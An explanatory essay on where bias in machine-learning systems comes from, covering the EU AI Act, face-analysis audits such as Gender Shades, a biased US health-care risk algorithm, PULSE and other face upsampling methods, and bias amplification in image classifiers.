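The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding and puts more emphasis on data. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems that learn from data to examine the training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must then take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The datasets must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

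Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. A system's biased outputs may become inputs for its later operation, a problem that clean starting data cannot prevent. Article 14, on human oversight, covers another problem that arises in use, people's tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations.

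The Act therefore broadly fits the view that bias can come from any stage of development, but its most detailed duties on bias concern datasets. It has no comparable rules on the choice of loss function or the size of a model. Its high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so these articles probably would not apply to an app that labels holiday photos.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Article 10 already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Commission wanted to extend a similar permission to other AI systems and models. This matters for Hooker's second condition because developers cannot rebalance a dataset by ethnicity, or check accuracy for each ethnic group, without knowing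 who belongs to which group. The Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The new deadlines would be December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The data view among developers

Interviews are a better source on what developers believe than frameworks and laws, which do not show it. For *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (2023), Aquino, Carter and colleagues interviewed 72 people involved with medical AI, including clinicians, regulators and ten developers or data scientists.

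Most participants considered bias a problem, and several who build systems attributed it to the data. One bioinformatics researcher said, "You're only as good as the data", and added that the data came mainly from white people. A developer said that the scientific answer was good representation, with enough samples from every group, but that achieving it lay outside science and technology. Another developer admitted to using biased datasets and said the team used whatever data it could get.

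These answers support Isbell's worry. Developers who blame the data, and think supplying better data is somebody else's job, have little reason to examine their own decisions. Other participants disagreed. One researcher pointed to the assumptions that developers make when they set a model's parameters or leave them at their defaults.

A small group denied that medical AI had a bias problem, at least in Australia, where the study was based. "An image is just an image that you create from a machine", one developer said, and a clinician argued that a rib fracture is a rib fracture whatever the patient's colour. That argument may hold for ribs, but it doesn't hold for all medical images. Aquino and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier, trained mainly on pictures of light skin, that was about half as accurate on the lesions of African American patients.

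The interviews show that some people who build medical systems still think bias comes from the data. They cannot show how common this view is, because the researchers recruited participants through Twitter, newsletters and direct invitations, and later chose participants to fill gaps in their analysis.

Published work also tends to emphasise data. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a literature review, lists programming errors and the use of one population's data for another among the sources of bias, then sums up the result with the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine*, quotes an analysis of 36 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that many attributed the problem to biased data while few included the role of human systems and institutions.

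### The critique from power

Some critics think the whole argument is too narrow. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, begin with Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 the company's algorithm rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America, and Facebook cancelled their accounts. One explanation is that the training data contained too few such names. Miceli and colleagues find this explanation insufficient, though not wrong, because it leaves out who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs the rule at all.

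Miceli and colleagues also argue that data is always biased, because people always produce it for some purpose and from some point of view. They question the common definition of data bias as a systematic distortion that researchers can measure against a reference sample, because it assumes that an undistorted version exists.

Their account of annotators, the workers who label data, is one example. Many studies treat annotators' opinions as a source of error and look for ways to restrain them. But annotators are often poorly paid and closely supervised, and they apply categories that managers and clients give them. If a photo dataset's only label for unfamiliar clothes is "costume", correcting the annotators' prejudices will not add a better label.

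Miceli and colleagues borrow the phrase "a seductive diversion" from an essay that Nissenbaum wrote with Julia Powles more than twenty years after she and Friedman classified the sources of bias. The worry is that researchers work on repairing bias while nobody asks whether a system should exist. Accurate face recognition can be dangerous when an oppressive government uses it. Improving it for dark-skinned people may even hurt them if the police already watch their communities closely.

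The surveillance example is convincing because it describes a harm that would remain even if the system were equally accurate for every group. The claim that data is always biased is less helpful for explaining a particular failure, because if it applies to every dataset, it cannot explain why one classifier fails on dark-skinned women and another does not. Miceli and colleagues do accept that removing bias sometimes reduces harm, and they present their paper as a commentary rather than a systematic review.

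Arriagada-Bruneau extends the criticism to the pipeline view. Engineers who look for bias at every stage may still treat it as a separate flaw that they can find and remove, which she calls the "isolationist problem". She proposes managing bias as a permanent condition, with attention to the setting, responsible institutions and repeated review. Regulators and the organisations that use AI would then share the work that now falls mostly to engineers. Anyone correcting a specific error, such as an insulting photo label, would still have to find out what caused it.

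## When does better data remove a bias, and when does it not?

Better data removes a bias when a system fails a group because its training data contain too few good examples of that group. It helps much less when the labels measure the wrong thing, since a larger dataset may only make the same mistake more consistent. The best-known success for the view that bias comes from data is in face analysis, and the clearest failures are in hiring and health care.

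### Gender Shades and the re-audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that labels faces in photos as male or female. The paper first examined two test sets that other researchers were using. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience.

They therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments had a high share of women, and the mix of countries gave a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii,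 which sells its software as Face++.

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but all three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set and accounted for more than 60% of the errors.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company. The error rates for the worst-served group and for lighter-skinned men were:

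| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

Microsoft, Megvii and IBM had released new versions between the two tests. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points without any loss of accuracy for lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had large gaps in accuracy between groups. Public criticism may have pushed the other three to act, though nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017.

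Photo quality cannot explain most of the gap. The portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately. These were comparable in resolution to the European ones and showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. On these alone, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

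### How much of the improvement came from data

Microsoft and IBM credited changes to both their data and their software. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test datasets, started collecting more data with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improved the classifier. Quartz reported that IBM told the researchers its new service used "different training data and different recognition capabilities". Because the companies changed the data and the software together, the two audits cannot show how much each change contributed. Megvii did not reply to the researchers.

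The vendors also did not document what data they had used before. The usual explanation, that they had trained on too few dark-skinned faces, is probably too simple for Face++. In 2017 it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, its lowest error rate for any of the four groups. A general shortage of dark-skinned faces should have raised the error rate for both. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were less common in the training data. If so, the bias still comes from the data, but balancing the dataset by skin tone alone might not remove it.

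The size of the improvement also depends on how it is measured. IBM tested its new software on a similar set of faces and got an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the re-audit. But IBM counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The re-audit is also limited, because it used the same parliamentary portraits as the first audit. The set had not been released, but the original paper explained how to rebuild it, so a company could have tuned its product to official portraits. Such a product may do worse on ordinary snapshots.

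A cleaner experiment changes only the training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise chest diseases in X-rays and varied the proportion of men and women in the training images. Across three network designs and two public datasets, performance consistently dropped for whichever sex was under-represented.

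This is better evidence for the data view than the face audits, because the researchers controlled the makeup of the training set themselves.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Deciding whether two photos show the same person is a different task from guessing someone's gender, and mistakes can do more damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to misidentification by face recognition, as of March 2026. These cases involve false positives, where the software matches photos of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person.

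In its 2019 study, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With good-quality application photos, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans.

However, some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the large gap in false positives between Asian and white faces. Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, thought this was an encouraging sign that more diverse training data could produce fairer results, according to NIST. Asian developers may well have trained on more Asian faces. But NIST tests finished software and does not see how developers trained it, so the pattern fits the view that bias comes from training data without proving it.

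NIST has continued these tests, and its *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, updated in March 2025, of how false positives vary by age, sex and race. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people overall produce a false match. It then compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. These pairs are harder to tell apart than random pairs because the two people are more likely to look alike.

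NIST attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and lists under-representation in the training data as one possible reason for group differences. These explanations are compatible because a network learns which details distinguish one person from another. If few of its training faces are East Asian, it may learn details that separate Europeans well and East Asians badly. More varied data should help, although it would not make close relatives easy to tell apart.

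### A heart-attack detector and a hiring model

Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to explain why adding data can remove one bias but not another. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. After she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, it improves. Her colleague, who is hiring laboratory technicians, trains a model on résumés and people's ratings of them. The model recommends far fewer women than men. He adds many more women's résumés, but its recommendations don't change.

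The heart-attack model had too few examples of women, so adding more could help. The hiring model had learned from ratings that undervalued women, so adding more résumés with the same kind of ratings would not remove the bias.

Suresh and Guttag also describe this formally. They write X for the real traits of the people a system is meant for, such as their skills, and Y for the real outcome of interest, such as how well they would do the job. A developer never has X and Y for everybody. Three functions stand between them and the dataset:

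- **s**, the sampling function, picks which people enter the dataset.
- **r** turns their real traits X into recorded features X′, such as the words on a résumé.
- **t** turns the real outcome Y into a recorded label Y′, such as a rating.

The developer wants a model that predicts a real outcome from real inputs, but can only train it on recorded versions of both. Adding women's records changes how the recorded inputs represent the real ones. That is enough to fix the heart-attack model if the recorded diagnoses are sound. It doesn't fix the hiring model, because the problem there is how the recorded outcome relates to the one the developer wants to predict.

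Suppose that men and women applying for a job deserve an average rating of 7 out of 10, but the raters take a point off every woman, so the recorded average for women is about 6. If individual ratings typically vary by 2 points, the average of 50 women's ratings has a standard error of about 0.28 points, and the average of 5,000 has a standard error of about 0.03. The larger sample gives a much more precise estimate of 6, but the average they deserve is 7. A model that learns to predict these ratings accurately will also learn the penalty.

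Anyone who collects more data of the same kind therefore assumes that r and t are already acceptable. When they aren't, Suresh and Guttag recommend changing how people measure or label the data, for instance by using annotators who understand the setting. But if the sample is the problem, choosing a new label or loss function may be misguided.

Sampling can sometimes help with historical bias. A developer can choose a sample that does not mirror the world, for example one with a higher share of women among engineers than the profession has. This changes how the data is sampled more purposefully than collecting more data does.

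Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so a photo may lose detail in a dark-skinned face before anyone trains a model on it. More photos taken with the same settings would lose the same detail.

Amazon built a real counterpart to the hiring model. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US Congress that the company's internal recruiting tool, which learned from ten years of hiring data, ranked candidates lower if their résumés included the word "women's" or the names of certain women's colleges. The tool could treat women differently even without a field for sex, because other words on the résumé indicated it. The bias may have come from a shortage of women's résumés as well as from past decisions about them.

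### Accurate data, wrong target

The strongest real example of a bad label comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as more attention from nurses, and many use commercial software to choose whom to invite. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They used a large teaching hospital's records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

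The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered those above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically, and would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected.

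The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital used that prediction as a measure of medical need. Sick people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. The cost records were accurate, and the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking only the accuracy of its predictions would have revealed little wrong.

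Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias by changing what the model was trained to predict. Using the same hospital's data, they trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the first and 26.7% in the second. When the researchers worked with the software's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. Adding more Black patients' records would not have helped, because those patients' costs would also have been low for their level of illness.

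It is hard to say whether this was a fault of the data or of the design. A supporter of the data view can point out that the label is part of the training data and that the researchers fixed the problem by replacing the label. In Suresh and Guttag's framework, measurement bias also counts as a data problem.

On the other hand, the records were correct, and the hospital already had the data for a better target. Someone chose to predict cost instead, the kind of choice Barocas and Selbst had described in hiring.

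A practical way to separate design faults from data faults is to ask whether the developers could have avoided the bias by making a different decision with the records they already had. That was possible in the hospital case, so the bias was mainly a design fault, but the developers in the heart-attack case needed records of more women. Supporters of the data view can still count the hospital case as a data problem if they treat every choice about data as "data", but that definition includes much of what supporters of the pipeline view call design, and it makes it less clear to a developer what to fix.

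### Balancing a dataset

A developer can try to avoid both problems by balancing the dataset so that every label appears equally often with each group. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using two public collections of photographs of everyday scenes, one labelled with objects and the other with activities, such as cooking. They selected images from these collections so that each label appeared about as often with women as with men.

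Wang and colleagues then measured what they called leakage. They used a second program to predict the gender of the person in a photo from a list of labels alone. If the program is more accurate with a model's predicted labels than with the true labels, the model has strengthened the link between gender and the labels. To make the comparison fair, they accounted for the model's ordinary mistakes. They found that models trained on the balanced images amplified the link about as much as models trained on the original ones.

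They explain that people can balance only what they have labelled. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children appear more often in the photos of women, and nobody has labelled the children. A model may learn to use children as a sign of cooking. It will then predict "cooking" more readily for women in new photos, even though its training labels were balanced.

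Labelling the children would deal with that example, but the next hidden link might be a kitchen, a piece of clothing or the angle of the camera. Balancing every combination of just ten yes-or-no features means filling 1,024 groups with enough photos. The experiment is still consistent with the view that bias comes from data, since the model picks up the hidden link from the images, but it suggests that fixing the data is a less practical remedy. Wang and colleagues instead changed the training method so that the network kept less information about gender.

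*On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues, 2021) agrees with Hooker that developers often cannot fix unfairness by resampling or reweighting their data, and may do better to change the algorithm. Nieto and Larrazabal also ran the X-ray experiment, which gave them good reason to believe in balancing data. Their paper is a commentary, not a new experiment, but it shows that researchers can accept strong evidence that data matters without expecting it to solve every problem.

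### Predicting when more data will help

Collecting data is expensive, so it is useful to know beforehand whether it will close a gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) proposed a way to find out in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They divide a model's average error for each group into three parts:

error for a group = bias + variance + noise

Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error that remains because the chosen kind of model is too simple for the group's real pattern or otherwise unsuited to it. Variance is the error that comes from a limited sample, and it makes predictions change when the developer trains on a different sample. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the recorded features don't contain enough information to predict the label.

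The gap between two groups is the difference between their total errors, so bias, variance and noise can each contribute to it. More examples reduce variance, and a more suitable model reduces bias. To reduce noise, the developer has to record new features about the same people, such as an extra blood test. "Get better data" can therefore mean either collecting more examples or recording new features.

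To see which project is worthwhile, a developer can train the model on samples of increasing size and draw a learning curve for each group. Chen and colleagues fit curves of this form:

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the floor it approaches. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but δ stays the same.

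Suppose that two groups both have an α of 0.8, a β of 0.5 and a floor of 4%. The majority group, with 10,000 examples, has an error of 4.8%, and the minority group, with 400, has an error of 8%. This gap of 3.2 points comes entirely from sample size, and it disappears once the minority group also has 10,000 examples. Now suppose that the minority group's floor is 7%. The gap starts at 6.2 points and falls to 3 points when the two samples are equal. Enlarging both samples equally won't reduce it further, so the developer should look at the features or the model instead.

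This simplification treats the two groups' samples separately, but in a shared model, one group's data can affect the other's results. A fitted curve may also be unreliable far beyond the sample sizes the developer has tried.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to predictions of income, hospital deaths and book ratings. They concluded that collecting data can often reduce discrimination without reducing accuracy. This supports the data view when the labels are sound, and it is an argument against forcing a model to be fair by making it less accurate for the group it serves best.

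However, the method can miss bias in the recorded labels because it measures error against them. The hospital software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so there was little gap in error for the method to break down. The hiring model could likewise match its biased ratings perfectly. A developer therefore has to check that the label means the same thing for every group before using a learning curve to decide how much data to buy.

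### What data collection costs people

Even when more data would remove a bias, someone has to supply it. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only 1,270 portraits of public figures to test commercial systems, and governments had already published them. Training a face-recognition system takes far more images, usually of private individuals.

In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to meet the demand for more varied faces. IBM took the pictures from the photo site Flickr, where their owners had uploaded them under licences that allowed reuse. The owners had not agreed to help build face-recognition systems, and many of the people pictured had not agreed to any use of their images.

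Checking for bias also conflicts with privacy, because it requires personal details. Nieto and colleagues point out that a few of these details combined, such as postcode, age and sex, can identify someone. Making the details less precise protects people but also makes the data less useful.

Google tried the remedy that the data view recommends, collecting more diverse data, so that its Pixel 4 phone would unlock reliably for people of every skin tone. Its stated aim was to make the phone fair and secure for a diverse range of users. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors had been scanning faces for the company. Workers said that their managers had told them to look for people with darker skin, and that one team had gone to Atlanta to approach homeless people. They offered $5 gift cards, and some workers said they had been encouraged to hurry people past the consent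 form or to describe the scan as a game. Google suspended the work and said it was investigating.

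## Can the learning method add bias of its own?

The best-studied case of a learning method making a bias worse is PULSE, a program that turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man in 2020. People argued at the time over whether its training photos were to blame. Other researchers have since tested PULSE and rival programs on data whose make-up they controlled. In most of these tests, the data determined which group got worse results, and the method strongly affected how much worse they were.

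### How PULSE makes a face

Shrinking a photo from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 16 by 16 replaces every 4,096 pixels with one. So much detail is lost that a huge number of different faces would shrink to the same small picture. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) set out to find a realistic face among them.

They used StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia had trained on 70,000 photos from Flickr. Given a list of random numbers, StyleGAN produces a picture of a person who does not exist. PULSE searches for numbers that give a suitable face:

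1. It starts from random numbers and generates a face.
2. It shrinks that face to the size of the blurred photo.
3. It measures the difference between the two small pictures.
4. It adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats the process 100 times.

The search has to stay close to the kind of numbers StyleGAN was given in training, because other numbers tend to produce distorted faces or no face at all.

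Step 3 compares only a few coloured squares, so a light-skinned face in shadow may match them as well as a dark-skinned face in good light. The blurred photo often isn't enough to determine what the person looks like, and the result depends on which faces the search reaches first.

Menon and colleagues looked for the cause of the bias themselves. Neither changing the region that PULSE searched nor starting from many different random points made a difference. They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups, using 100 photos per group from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of the photos of Black people, 83.4% of those of white people and 90.2% of those of Latino people. White people had the second-lowest rate of the seven groups, so failed searches cannot explain why the results were so often white.

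These percentages measure how often the search found any matching face, whatever its race. Some coverage mistook them for the accuracy of a retrained, fairer PULSE, but the team had not retrained anything.

The remaining possible source was the generator, StyleGAN. Menon and colleagues cited an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian, and concluded that PULSE had probably inherited the bias. They told The Register (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020) that they had missed it earlier because they tested PULSE on celebrity photos, about 90% of which showed white people.

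The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed about the cause. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), he got more non-white faces from the same generator and the same pixelated Obama by changing the search to start from various random points. His result conflicts with the team's own test of random starts, and a handful of pictures of one man is not enough evidence to determine the cause.

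A larger comparison supports Klingemann's general point. *Identity and Attribute Preserving Thumbnail Upscaling* (2021) compared four versions of the search objective on 1,000 FairFace photos. With the basic objective, a race classifier put only 20.5% of the generated faces in the same group as the original. The share rose to 53.5% when the objective also rewarded similarity to the blurred face, and to 92.1% when it included the person's race. Because the last version was given the person's race, its result doesn't show how well a program can guess it. But the result does suggest that the generator could produce suitable faces and that the basic search was missing them.

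PULSE loses other traits too. In *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020) gave it shrunken pictures of people wearing glasses, and 89.8% of the pictures it returned showed no glasses.

### Why the likeliest answer favours the majority

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues explain how a search for the best answer can magnify an imbalance. Suppose that 80% of photos show dogs and 20% show cats, and a program has to draw the animal in a blurred photo. The blur is so heavy that a randomly chosen cat is only twice as likely as a randomly chosen dog to produce even the most cat-like blurred photo.

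Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of information by multiplying each animal's share of the photos by how well it explains the blur:

- **Dog:** 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- **Cat:** 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

For the most cat-like photo, the probability of a dog is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. It is higher for every other photo. A program that maximises its accuracy will draw a dog every time, because drawing even one cat would lower its expected score. It will be right about the 80% of photos that show dogs and miss all the cats.

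With these proportions, the program would draw a cat only if the evidence favoured a cat by more than four to one. If cats and dogs were equally common, the same two-to-one evidence would make a cat the better guess.

In this example, cats make up 20% of the data but none of the output. The data explain why the output favors dogs, but the rule "always give the most likely answer" removes cats entirely.

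### Drawing from all the plausible images

Posterior sampling picks a sharp image at random, weighted by how probable each one is given the blurred image, instead of always picking the most likely one. For the most cat-like photo in the example, it would pick a dog two times in three and a cat one time in three. Running it again may give a different result, so someone who doesn't recognise themselves in the image can try again.

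Jalal and colleagues tested both approaches on real photos of cats and dogs. They trained three generators on sets of photos that were 20%, 50% and 80% cats, and tested each on photos with the same proportion of cats as its training set. The table gives the results for photos shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

| Training photos | Method | Cats drawn as dogs | Dogs drawn as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
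| 20% cats, 80% dogs | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | PULSE | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) |
| Half and half | PULSE | 160 of 500 (32%) | 179 of 500 (36%) |
| Half and half | Posterior sampling | 119 of 500 (24%) | 146 of 500 (29%) |

These results support both sides of the argument about data. The bias went against whichever animal was rarer in training, and reversing the proportions reversed it, which fits LeCun's prediction about retraining PULSE on photos from Senegal. But the size of the bias depended on the method. In the first test, cats made up 20% of the animals, 18% of posterior sampling's pictures and only 5% of PULSE's, although both methods used the same generator.

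Posterior sampling did not treat cats and dogs equally. When cats were rare, it still got most of them wrong, because it makes about as many mistakes on cats as on dogs and there are fewer cats. The effect is clearest when photos are shrunk to a single pixel, which contains almost no information. The program is then effectively guessing, and it guesses "cat" one time in five. It should get about 100 of the 125 cats and about 100 of the 500 dogs wrong, and the actual counts were 102 and 106.

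No method could have avoided this entirely. Jalal and colleagues prove that two reasonable standards of fairness conflict whenever one group is a majority and the blur makes mistakes unavoidable. One standard requires the output to have the same mix of groups as the input, and the other requires every group to have the same error rate. Suppose a program gets 75% of dogs and 75% of cats right. Given 80 photos of dogs and 20 of cats, it draws 60 dogs correctly and turns 5 cats into dogs, so the error rates are equal but only 65 of its pictures show dogs, instead of 80.

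Posterior sampling meets the first standard. For two groups, it can also meet the second if the developer reweights the data so that both groups count equally, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Without reweighting, posterior sampling doesn't need group labels, and Jalal and colleagues consider this a major advantage for faces. People disagree about racial categories, and a program with equal error rates for white and Asian people may have unequal rates once someone divides Asian people into South and East Asian.

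### Retraining the face programs on balanced data

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) moved from cats and dogs to people, the subject of the original complaint. They trained each of five face-sharpening programs separately on two sets of photos. One was FairFace, with about 87,000 photos spread roughly evenly over seven racial categories. They made the other, UnfairFace, by selecting about 20,000 of those photos, more than 80% of them of white people. They then gave each program 1,400 blurred faces, 200 per category, and used a classifier to measure how often the apparent race changed.

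| Method | Race changed, mostly white training data | Race changed, balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, adjusted for fairness | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

Pixel2Style2Pixel uses a trained network to convert the blurred photo into the generator's numbers without a search. DDRM (denoising diffusion restoration models) starts from noise and removes it step by step.

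With the same set of photos, mostly of white people, DDRM changed a person's apparent race about twice as often as posterior sampling did. Balancing the photos almost halved DDRM's errors but hardly affected posterior sampling or PULSE. The benefit of better data therefore depended on the method, and vice versa, which fits Raginsky's objection to LeCun that learning results from an interaction between the two.

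PULSE gave its strangest results when the input contained no information about race. Laszkiewicz and colleagues made averages of many faces, shrank them to 4 by 4 pixels and generated 100 sharp versions of each. When trained on photos of mostly white people, PULSE produced almost only white faces. When trained on racially balanced photos, it produced no white faces, and nearly all the faces looked Southeast Asian or Latino, so balancing the data changed the direction of the bias without removing it. After balanced training, posterior sampling and DDRM came close to an even mix but still produced too few Black faces.

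The comparison has some weaknesses. The balanced set was also four times larger, which may account for part of the improvement. PULSE and posterior sampling also use different kinds of generator, so the gap between them is not due only to how they search. The race classifier was only about 71% accurate on FairFace, although the team reduced this problem by testing on photos that the classifier had labelled correctly. None of the five programs passed a statistical test of fairness, even with balanced training data.

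### A quality setting that removes minorities

The generator can also add bias through a common setting for improving picture quality. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained a later version of StyleGAN on three sets of 12,000 faces, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest were white. Without that setting, the generated faces had nearly the same proportions as the training photos, within the margin of error.

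Truncation, which pulls the generator's random numbers towards their average, changed the result. It makes the pictures cleaner, since unusual combinations of numbers are more likely to give a flawed face, but also less varied. In a generator trained on the Flickr photos that Nvidia had used, Black people made up 4% of the faces without truncation and 0% with medium truncation.

Truncation makes whichever group is rare even rarer. In the generator trained on 80% Black faces, it reduced the share of white faces. Maluleke and colleagues call this a symmetric bias in the algorithm and suggest reducing it with well-balanced training data.

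Developers still have a reason to use the setting. When people compared pairs of pictures, they preferred the truncated one 58.7% of the time. A team that tunes its generator for quality alone would therefore choose truncation, and might never check who had disappeared from the pictures. These judgments of quality are also suspect, because when people compared real photos in the same way, they preferred those of white people to those of Black people 55.2% of the time. This might reflect worse photos of Black people in the dataset or bias among the raters, whose backgrounds nobody recorded.

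### Bias amplification in classifiers

Classifiers can exaggerate patterns in their data as well. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used about 60,000 photos of 212 activities to study programs that label the activity in a photo and identify who is doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of men among the people doing it, both in the training labels and in the programs' predictions for new photos.

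Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training photos but 16% in the program's predictions. Their share fell from 40% to 12% for "serving" and rose from 88% to 100% for "tuning". On average, the program increased existing imbalances by 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already made up at least 70% of the people. In a second test, on 66 kinds of object, the average increase was 3.6 points.

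The cause is similar to the one in the example with cats and dogs. The program labels the activity and the person together, so a kitchen scene counts as evidence that the person is a woman. When the person's sex is hard to see, "woman" is the more likely answer, so the program gives it nearly every time instead of two times in three.

The program amplified the imbalance for only about 46% of activities, so the results varied a good deal around the average. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) criticized the measure for mixing different kinds of amplification and not allowing for how common each group is overall. They proposed a measure that distinguishes the mistake of predicting "woman" because someone is cooking from that of predicting "cooking" because someone is a woman.

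Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem without collecting new photos. They adjusted the program's predictions as a batch, so that the share of men predicted for each activity stayed within 5 points of the share in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the method needs many photos at once, and it aims only to match the imbalance in the training data, so men would still be a minority of the predicted cooks.

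Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used Wang and Russakovsky's measure in a more controlled experiment. They took standard collections of small pictures, such as pictures of clothes, and randomly divided the types of object into a "positive" and a "negative" class. They then inverted some of the pictures to create two artificial groups. By inverting more of the negative pictures than of the positive ones, they could set the link between group and class to any strength, even though inversion had nothing to do with what a picture showed.

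The networks made the link stronger than it was in the training data at every level between no link and a perfect one. They amplified nothing when the data had no link, and a perfect link could not get any stronger.

How much stronger depended on choices that developers make for other reasons:

- **Size:** Both small and large networks amplified the link more than medium ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a large one can use the inversion to become more confident.
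- **Regularisation:** This is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The setting with the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the setting with the best accuracy, so a developer may have to choose between them.
- **Training time:** When the group was easier to recognise than the class, amplification was high early in training. When the class was easier, the networks weakened the link at first.
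- **Amount of data:** Networks trained on very small or very large sets seemed to amplify less.

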